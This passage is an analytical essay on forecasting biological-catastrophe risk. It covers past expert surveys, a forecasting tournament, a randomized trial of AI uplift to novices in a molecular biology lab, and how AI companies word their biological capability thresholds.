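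An infection, unlike a bomb, can spread from its victims to other people. If each case infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about ten cases on average and dies out. If each case infects 1.1 others, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, a vaccine or a change in behaviour stops it. A small difference in how well a pathogen spreads can therefore lead to millions of cases instead of a handful, and data on bombings provide no information about this effect.

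JASON recognised this weakness in its own example. A curve fitted to past attacks provides no information about a type of attack that has not happened yet, and it can badly underestimate the total risk if such attacks are rare but very deadly. JASON cites a terrorist nuclear weapon, and a contagious pathogen is another example. In an appendix on Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, JASON remarks that anyone sensible would have hesitated to infer the colour of Australian swans from European ones, and there is similar reason to hesitate before inferring the death toll of an epidemic from those of car bombs.

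Using only biological incidents would be more relevant but would leave very little data. JASON asks whether there are enough small incidents to estimate a distribution, and whether a large attack would follow the same distribution. The two best-known cases are Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to spread anthrax near Tokyo in 1993, which failed because the group used a harmless vaccine strain, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so neither case was a small version of an epidemic.

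JASON suggests filling the gap with records of hoaxes, threats, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and checking whether these rise and fall with small successful attacks. Such records could be misleading, because groups may hide their work and some exaggerate it, as JASON notes Iraq did under Saddam Hussein. The records could still help to estimate how many people attempt attacks, which is one of the weakest inputs in Righetti's model.

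For the step from release to epidemic, accidental laboratory infections may be the closest equivalent to small earthquakes, because an escaped virus spreads by the same process whether it infects three people or three million. Natural outbreaks could add evidence on how often a small cluster of cases grows into a large one. Neither source would show how an attacker's choice of pathogen changes the odds.

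### The Lugar survey of 2005

Researchers can also compare earlier expert forecasts with what happened. In late 2004 and early 2005, the office of Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, approached 132 specialists on weapons of mass destruction and received answers from 85. Two questions asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" in the next five years and the next ten. The median answers were 10% and 20%, and the averages were 19.7% and 32.6%. Answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0% to 100%.

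In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), written for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-examined the survey and reported that no attack of the kinds it asked about had occurred since 2005. That seems right for a large biological attack, but the question never defined "major" or "numerous", so people would have disagreed about whether a repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters counted.

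They found many other faults. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew, and asked almost everyone about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, although nobody was an expert on all four. The survey did not collect reasons or ranges for the answers. Its charts put every answer from just above 0% to 9% in one group, which hides the difference between 0.1% and 9%. Across the questions about attacks, 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring groups. Many people probably wrote 50%, perhaps because they had no idea how likely an attack was.

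Lugar warned that the survey was not scientific, but of the 119 documents Booker and colleagues found that cited it, only 14 criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that cited particular numbers, 37 gave a median or an average, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

One figure that Booker and colleagues could not explain has a simple origin. Lugar's report put the combined risk of an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The five-year medians were 10% for nuclear, 10% for biological, 15% for chemical and 25% for radiological attacks. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

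1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 48%.

The same calculation with the ten-year medians of 20%, 20%, 15% and 40% gives 67%. Lugar's staff probably combined the medians in this way and rounded up. The chemical median is 15% for both periods, which would make sense only if the second five years carried no risk.

Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but their argument is weak. In one comparison, they count an answer as correct only if it was exactly 0%, which rewards people for calling a possible event impossible. In another, they convert the average five-year answers into rates, which give about a 50% chance of no attack in 15 years, and they compare this to flipping a coin. For biological attacks, their method gives a chance of e^(−3 × 0.197), or 55%. The absence of an attack can't count heavily against a forecast that made that outcome slightly more likely than not.

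The decade after 2005 passed without a biological attack. That outcome is 1.24 times as likely (0.99/0.80) under a forecast of 1% as under the experts' median of 20%. Using all four questions strengthens the evidence. If the four risks are independent, the medians imply a 33% chance of a decade with no attack of any kind, while forecasts of 1% on each question imply a 96% chance, about three times as high. This is a reason to suspect that the experts' forecasts were too high, but it doesn't show that 1% is correct.

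### The 2008 commission

In December 2008 the US Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism said that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Within days the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of such warnings, objected that the commission's report did not justify the claim in more than 100 pages. The commissioners mentioned only that they had talked to many experts.

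Whether the forecast came true depends on the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction". Booker and colleagues counted no such attack. But American federal law applies the term to ordinary bombs, and prosecutors used it to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber in 2013. The commission presumably did not mean home-made bombs, but its forecast did not specify a death toll or list the weapons that counted. A defender could therefore say a small attack fulfilled it, and a critic could dismiss a fairly large one.

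Suppose the commission meant 50%, the lowest probability that "more likely than not" allows, and no attack happened. A sceptic who had said 1% gave that outcome a 99% chance, so the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.50, or about 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give the sceptic's forecast a probability of 66%. The ratio would pass 20 to 1 only after five separate periods without an attack, each with a new pair of forecasts at the same probabilities.

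Repeated warnings can supply such a series. According to the Cato Institute, Graham Allison, one of the commissioners, wrote in 1995 that there was "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended. In 2004 he said a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the coming decade. If each warning meant a 50% chance, two periods without an attack favour a sceptic who said 1% each time by about 4 to 1. But Allison made the first warning conditional on there being no "determined program of action" and the second on America staying "on the current path". Governments did spend money securing nuclear material, so he could reply that the conditions never held. Without an agreed way to check the conditions, the years without an attack are not a proper test of either warning.

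### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked clearer questions, and put them to biological-risk experts and superforecasters alike. These are the medians that Williams reports for outcomes by 2100:

| Outcome | Biological-risk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
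| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |
| Other pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 8.14% | 3.63% |
| Other pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.85% | 1% |
| Other pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree most about the worst outcomes from engineered pathogens. Their medians differ by a factor of less than three for the death of 1% of humanity, and by a factor of 100 for extinction, defined here as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that a third of engineered epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. The main dispute is therefore over whether an epidemic that severe could go on to cause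 extinction, and neither laboratory trials nor records of past attacks can settle it.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by 2100. Some may have expected the danger to come mostly after 2050 or from an accident. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

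Fourteen biological-risk experts answered the first survey on catastrophe and extinction, but only seven answered the last, which produced the figures for those outcomes. Each expert median for them is therefore the fourth highest of seven answers. During the tournament, the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction from an engineered pathogen about tenfold. The experts' median rose slightly, but that may be because half of them left.

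Years without an engineered epidemic will not settle the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts put the probability of one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.8%. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, these forecasts are 0.039% and 0.010% a year. At those rates, it would take about 10,400 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

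The tournament also had questions with near deadlines, so its organisers could check whether superforecasters or experts were generally more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Their median probabilities of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ a hundredfold, and their records on the resolved questions give no reason to prefer either estimate.

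Parity does not show that the two groups are equally reliable on biological risk. The experts in the comparison came from several fields, and the questions covered AI, nuclear weapons and energy technology as well as biological weapons. Someone can be good at predicting battery prices without knowing how a novel virus would spread. The near-term questions about biological weapons were closer to the subject, but when a question asks whether a rare attack will happen within two or three years, the answer is almost always no, which would favour the lower forecast only slightly.

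## Testing forecasts on outcomes that do arrive

Questions about the steps towards an attack test forecasters better than questions about rare attacks, which almost always resolve as no. For example, the share of novices who complete a laboratory task could plausibly be 5% or 40%, and the answer is known within months. Before the result is known, researchers can also ask forecasters how much each possible result would change their estimate of the final risk. They can then check whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would, although they can't check those changes against an epidemic. The fullest example so far is the Active Site trial and the accompanying survey of 77 forecasters.

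### What the trial found

The trial's 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory in the summer of 2025, with almost no instructions. The half with AI could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The team registered its main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

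| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, which is a significant difference. But this comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out everyone who dropped out, and one significant result among several tasks can easily be luck.

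The last row of the table depends on nine people, four in one group and five in the other, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. For a tripling, the chance was 73%. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

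After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. The estimated improvement on the core sequence was 1.32-fold (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the AI models helped at all. On a typical task, the estimated improvement was 1.4-fold, with an 86% probability that they helped. A separate analysis of how far people got before they stopped gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the completion numbers, it deserves less weight than the registered measure. The results are good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

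### What the forecasters expected

While Active Site was still working on the trial, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The last column divides one median by the other, so it is only a rough guide to the uplift that individuals expected:

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
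|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance can explain the panel's error for the internet group but not for the group with models. If the true success rate without models had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about 0.4%. However, a median doesn't show the range of outcomes people thought possible, and a forecaster who said 16% with a range from 3% to 40% was not badly calibrated.

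The forecasts of uplift were more accurate than the forecasts of success rates. The panel's ratio of 2.25 falls within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists, who overestimated the novices most, implied the smallest relative uplift, and their ratio almost exactly matches the 1.32 that the pooled analysis later produced. Superforecasters therefore predicted the trial's success rates best, but it is doubtful that they also predicted uplift best, and uplift matters more for deciding whether AI has changed the risk.

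The differences between the groups are also statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, and the superforecasters' with those of all the experts. No difference reached the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, where *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large if the groups did not really differ. For the group with models, *p* was 0.065 in the virologists' comparison and 0.239 in the superforecasters'. For the internet group, the values were 0.179 and 0.727. When the researchers redrew the panel at random many times, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the draws, which is only suggestive evidence of a difference.

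Parry and colleagues ranked individuals by s-scores, which reward quantile forecasts for being both accurate and informative. But all 12 questions came from one study, so a single wrong assumption could make most of a person's answers inaccurate. If a forecaster's errors have a correlation of 0.5 between any two questions, the 12 questions provide about as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent ones. Someone who expected novices to fail at almost everything, for whatever reason, would have ranked near the top.

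The panel's overestimate may reflect a general bias, as Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies. Organisers could correct for this bias in advance, but only because such studies are common enough for someone to have measured it.

### How far the result should move the risk estimate

After the result, the panel's median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median of the 15 people with the best scores fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The top scorers' median fell by a larger proportion, although the result had surprised them least. This difference probably means little, because the median of 15 people is one person's answer and eight of the 15 did not change their estimates.

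Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models:

| Core-task success with models in the repeat | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers lie close to a straight line. If *s* is the success rate in percent, then

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × *s*.

This line implies that about 0.2 percentage points of the risk don't depend on how well novices do with AI, which seems reasonable for an event that includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states. But the line fits badly with the panel's forecasts from before the trial. The panel expected about 27% of the novices with models to succeed. The line gives a risk of 0.74% for that success rate, but the panel's median risk estimate was 0.3%.

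Part of the mismatch may come from comparing medians, but the trial's result can also justify both a lower risk estimate for today's models and a steeper rise if later models do better. Before the trial, the median forecaster thought that 12% of novices could complete the core tasks with the internet alone. Someone who believes this skill is that common, and knows that biological attacks are rare, should conclude that something other than skill is holding attackers back, so more skill would add little to the risk. The trial found that only about 6% of novices succeeded, which made lack of skill look like more of a barrier, and an AI that removed it look more dangerous.

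Lowering the estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% was defensible, but there is little support for the size of the drop. The drop is no larger than other inconsistencies in the panel's answers. For example, the panel gave 0.3% for a hypothetical repeat that finds 5%, but 0.2% after a real trial had found 5%. The trial also measured models from mid-2025, while the estimate is for 2028. The 30 people who left their estimates unchanged had good reasons to do so.

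Righetti's model of lone attackers helps in judging whether a fivefold uplift should double the risk. In his model, raising science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 5%, with nothing else changed, would increase the annual probability from 0.15% to about 0.28%, a little less than double. But that increase of 0.13 percentage points covers only lone attackers, and adding it to the panel's 0.3% gives 0.43%, which is below the panel's forecast of 0.7%. To reach 0.7%, a forecaster needs something like Righetti's further assumptions that AI would also help experts and lead more people to attempt attacks. The trial would not test those assumptions.

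### The error in the other direction

Forecasters looked too worried about AI in light of the trial, but not worried enough in light of the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so within about two months of the survey's end.

The superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, those in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. So the group that came closest on the laboratory trial had done worst on AI progress. A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results, because AI changed little for novices in the laboratory while its own test scores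 rose substantially. If so, the superforecasters' success on the trial is weaker evidence that they understand the biology than it seems.

The two mistakes push a risk estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching some test score by next year, and that reaching it would add 2 percentage points to the risk. She expects AI to add 0.2 points. If AI is certain to reach the score but doing so adds only 0.2 points, her total is right even though both of her inputs are wrong by a factor of ten. Once she learns that AI has reached the score, if she corrects only that input, her estimate will rise to 2 points, which is ten times too high. Organisers can catch such cancelling errors by scoring each step separately instead of scoring only the total.

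Trials of people show a similar gap between tests and laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* compares the Active Site trial with the study of novices on computer-based tasks, in which those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A forecaster who applied that ratio to the laboratory would have expected about 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks (4.16 × 6.6%), the same as the panel's median.

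### A consistency check

As the section on defining the event showed, one person can consistently hold both of the 2025 survey's medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, only if they give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that capability. The experts met this condition when they answered. Most of them expected the capability after 2030, so they would naturally have put its chance of arriving by early 2026 below 20%.

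The conditional forecasts faced a harder test once AI had the capability. Someone who forecasts 1.5% given the capability should still forecast 1.5% on learning that AI has it, unless she has also learned something else relevant. But when Parry and colleagues first surveyed their panel, some months after o3 had met the condition, the median forecast was 0.3%.

Several explanations, some better than others, would not count against the original experts. The later panel consisted of different people, who may have been less worried from the start. Some of them may not have known that a model had passed the test, or may not have thought of it while answering.

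The change in the event's definition does not explain the difference between the estimates, since the later survey's broader event should have received a higher estimate, if anything.

A panel's median forecasts can break the 20% limit even if each member's forecasts are consistent. Suppose three people put the risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% overall, and at 1.5%, 0.3% and 2% given the capability. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the survey. The second and third people think the capability makes no difference to the risk, so they can give it any probability, and the 20% limit does not apply to the panel as a whole. But when the capability arrives, all three should move to their second numbers, which makes the median 1.5%. The use of medians therefore can't justify a panel forecast of 0.3% after that, if the members are the same and have learned nothing else.

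The early pass changed what the test seemed to measure, which explains the fall from 1.5% to 0.3% better than new safeguards do. Experts who had imagined a 2030s model that was good at everything instead saw a 2025 model that was good at answering questions about experiments. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. But in the 2025 survey, even safeguards on models combined with compulsory DNA screening cut the experts' estimate by only a factor of three, while the fall was a factor of five. The screening was also not in place everywhere, though Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* has since listed a report in *Science* of new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

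The troubling explanation is that people may raise their estimate simply because a scenario sounds alarming, then return to their usual number once it has happened and nothing terrible has followed. If so, the 1.5% was never a prediction of what the experts would believe, and a company or government can't rely on conditional forecasts for one of their main uses, deciding in advance what to do when a model passes a test.

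The Forecasting Research Institute's planned repeat with the original experts could settle much of this. The institute would have to compare each expert's new estimate with that expert's own conditional forecast, rather than compare medians, and ask whether the expert knew that a model had passed. It should also ask experts whose estimates have not changed what news offsets the capability. An expert who can point to a safeguard or to the laboratory trial has a much better justification than one who simply no longer finds 1.5% believable.

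### Other outcomes worth forecasting

A good intermediate outcome happens often enough to count, and is much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Foiled plots could meet both conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police uncover an average of two biological plots a year if AI is not attracting new attackers and six a year if it is. Over two years, the expected totals are four and 12. If the police uncover exactly four, the evidence favours the safer hypothesis by

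e^(12 − 4) × (4/12)^4 = 37 to 1.

Distinguishing 0.3% from 1.5% that firmly would take well over two centuries without an epidemic. The number of foiled plots depends on police effort as well as on the plotters. If a security agency doubles its staff working on biological threats, it may uncover twice as many plots even if the danger has not changed. Prosecutors also choose what to make public. A forecast of foiled plots therefore needs a fixed source and some measure of police effort. A government could run such a question internally, using records that nobody outside will see.

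Tests of screening are easier to interpret because the testers place orders that they know a DNA supplier should refuse, then count how many go through. If 10 of 100 test orders succeed, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is far more precise than most inputs to a risk model. Forecasters could predict the rate for the next round of tests, and testers could compare the rates before and after a new screening law takes effect. However, the rate per order may understate an attacker's chance of getting the DNA, because someone refused by one supplier may try others, and the suppliers that agree to be tested are probably the careful ones.

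Laboratory accidents are the most common of the three, and they bear directly on the part of the risk that involves no attacker. An article in the *British Medical Journal* describes disease outbreaks from laboratory leaks as "not uncommon". A forecaster who predicts next year's reported accidents well has shown some knowledge of how often pathogens escape, but not of how AI affects attackers. A rise in reports may also only mean that laboratories are reporting accidents more honestly.

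### Waiting for a trial with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The review that reports the 4.16-fold figure dates from September 2026 and still relies on the Active Site trial for laboratory evidence. The closest thing to an update is a re-analysis of that trial by Rodriguez and colleagues, who read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work.

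The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the 12 successes give a rate of 41%. That strengthens the case that a trial with newer models would find more uplift, but this remains a prediction. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway, and nobody has applied the same re-analysis to the other core tasks.

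After seeing the 2025 result, the panel forecast the results of a repeat. The median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would produce a wider spread, since a true rate of 7% would usually give between two and nine successes. Fifteen successes would be very hard to reconcile with the panel's view, because the chance of that many at a true rate of 7% is less than one in a thousand.

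A smaller improvement would be much harder to detect. A trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 6.6% and 11%. Even if the panel's forecast for 2030 is correct, a trial of the 2025 size would probably find no significant difference. Intermediate measures, such as how far people get, need fewer participants but are less direct evidence of the outcome that matters.

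METR argues for repeating such trials about twice a year, and reports that AI companies launched four leading models while this trial was running. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million but says the main obstacle to repeating it is a shortage of people who can run such trials, since this one needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, so a repeat could test a 2025 model beside a 2026 one to separate the improvement in AI from any change in how well people use it. METR also values recording forecasts before the result, because otherwise many experts could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it.

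### Whether accuracy on steps carries over

The main objection to this strategy is that someone can forecast every step well and still be wrong about the catastrophe. The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, whose organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

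This result means that accurate forecasters did not lean towards high or low estimates of risk. Their estimates may still have been better than other people's, but nobody can know that before the outcomes arrive. The measure of accuracy was also noisy. If the true correlation between skill and a person's view of the risk were 0.5, and only 30% of the variation in scores on the resolved questions reflected skill rather than luck, the observed correlation would be about 0.5 × √0.3, or 0.27, which could be hard to distinguish from zero in a modest sample. But the finding does rule out the simplest use of the strategy, which was to find the best short-term forecasters and adopt their answer, because those forecasters don't agree on one.

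It seems safer to carry over the measurements than the forecasters' reputations. The Active Site trial gives anyone who estimates risk as a chain of steps a better figure for what novices can do in a laboratory, regardless of who predicted the result. But in the earlier example of a chain with six uncertain inputs, learning one of them exactly would reduce the possible error in the product only from a factor of about 15 to about 12 (3^√5). The gain would be even smaller if the number of people who would try were much more uncertain than the other inputs.

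## Reporting an estimate and using it in a decision

Most people who use an estimate of biological risk took no part in making it. They can't work out from a bare "0.3%" which event the forecasters meant, how much the forecasters disagreed, or what news would change their minds. A usable report defines the event and the period, states the conditions, and gives a central value and a range. It also includes the individual estimates, the reasons for them, the evidence that would change the number, and a date for revising it.

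### A model paragraph

All the figures in this example are invented:

> We estimate a 0.6% chance (about 1 in 170) that in 2029 people will release a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, that causes more than 100,000 excess deaths worldwide within three years. We assume that AI companies keep their present safeguards. The 0.6% is the mean of 40 panel members' estimates. The median is 0.2%, the middle half of the estimates range from 0.05% to 0.7%, and the full range is 0.001% to 6%. An appendix lists all 40 without names. If AI gave no help with biology, our estimate would be 0.3%. Members who answered above 2% expect that by 2028 anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best. Members who answered below 0.05% think that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Results from a laboratory trial of 2026 models are due in late 2027. If at least a quarter of the trial's novices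 with AI complete the core tasks, which we think has a 25% chance of happening, we would raise our estimate to 1.2%. Otherwise we would lower it to 0.4%. We will publish a revision by 31 January 2028.

The figure applies only if safeguards stay in place, so a company that is thinking of dropping them needs a separate estimate. Readers who prefer another way of combining the answers can use the appendix to do the calculation themselves.

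Readers can also check the planned revisions against the current estimate. Weighted by their chances, the possible revisions should average out to today's figure:

0.25 × 1.2% + 0.75 × 0.4% = 0.6%.

If the forecasters had planned to stay at 0.6% after a poor result, the average would be 0.75%, and they should already have raised their estimate. A panel's averages can depart slightly from this equality when its members disagree about the trial, but a large gap means that at least one member has not thought the revisions through.

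Some reasons for a biological risk estimate are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a procedure that forecasters could borrow. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discloses where it has removed material, and aims to have outside reviewers read a nearly complete version and publish their disagreements. The policy requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and the removals would prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

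### Why the mean matters in a decision

The model paragraph gives both a mean and a median because they can lead to opposite decisions. Take the safeguard from the break-even example, which costs $2 billion a year and pays for itself if the annual risk it addresses exceeds 0.3%. Suppose an adviser thinks that the true risk has one of three values:

| Possible annual risk | Chance that it is correct | Contribution to the mean | Loss avoided per year if correct |
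|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 45% | 0.02 points | $0.33 billion |
| 0.2% | 45% | 0.09 points | $1.33 billion |
| 4% | 10% | 0.40 points | $26.7 billion |

The median of 0.2% suggests doing without the safeguard, but the mean of 0.51% suggests buying it. The expected loss avoided is $3.4 billion a year.

The mean is the better guide. Suppose a government faces 1,000 unrelated risks that all fit this table. It buys no safeguards if it decides by the median, but if it decides by the mean, it spends $2,000 billion a year on them and avoids an average of about $3,400 billion in losses. Nearly four fifths of the avoided losses come from the 100 or so risks whose probability really is 4%. The government has to protect against all 1,000 because it doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

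The mean's reliability depends on the weight given to the highest value. If the adviser gave the 4% risk a probability below about 4.5% and split the rest equally among the other values, the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost. Someone who distrusts the high value should argue for a lower weight rather than switch to the median, which has almost the same effect as giving that value no weight, without anyone having to defend that choice. The median is still useful for describing what a typical panel member thinks.

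### How AI companies word their thresholds

AI companies mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company must add safeguards if a model can do it. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count that found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies.

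The table paraphrases the biological thresholds in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Capability |
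| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or create a biological threat without human help | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help attackers with low or medium resources enough to create a "material risk" of significant but not severe harm | Probability, in words |
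| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help such attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm, no figure |

These are the July 2026, April 2025 and April 2026 versions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new OpenAI framework was coming, but the company was still applying the April 2025 version in late October (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, so its verdicts on models from before and after that date may not be comparable.

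None of the thresholds includes a numerical probability. Google DeepMind comes closest by referring to expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe" harm or for an "acceptable" level of remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about probability, but "significantly" could mean 10% more likely or ten times as likely. Anthropic also promises to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it, but it doesn't require a number for either.

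The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. Against any of these baselines, a new model can count as offering a lot of help even if a rival's model already offers as much. These baselines are reasonable for measuring the total effect of AI, but someone deciding whether to release one more model also needs to know how much that release would add. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models later, when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

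A capability threshold also can't separate two releases of the same model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October to approved organisations only. It uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, but refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology. The underlying capability is the same, so any difference in risk comes from who can use each version and what it will answer.

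Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the expected harm by a factor that equals 1 for a model open to the public, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. As an invented example, suppose a public release would add 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk, and the factor for restricting access to approved laboratories is 0.05. The restricted release would then add 0.015 percentage points. They chose their own factors by judgement, and rate the evidence for this part of their model as the weakest.

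### "Treated as High as a precaution"

Companies often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may then act as though it has. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done this when it was "unable to rule out" that a model had reached a new level, even without direct evidence that it had. As early as June 2025, OpenAI executives expected forthcoming models to reach the High level in biology, according to Fortune (2025).

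This rule lets a company decide without publishing or even calculating a probability. It makes sense when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. Suppose safeguards for a model cost $50 million and would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion if the model has the dangerous capability. They are worth adding if the chance that it has the capability exceeds 5% ($50 million / $1 billion), so the company doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10% or 90%. But the decision still depends on the probability of an epidemic, because the $1 billion figure does.

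OpenAI applied the same caution to a single test when it scored GPT-Rosalind-6. Safety training can hide what a model knows, so OpenAI calculates one score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On the hazardous-knowledge test, the model scored 78.3% without this adjustment and 85.0% with it, and OpenAI treats a score above the 80% threshold as a sign of High capability. The rating did not depend on this test alone, because the model passed the High threshold on three of four tests after the adjustment.

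A developer can reverse a precautionary rating. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not.

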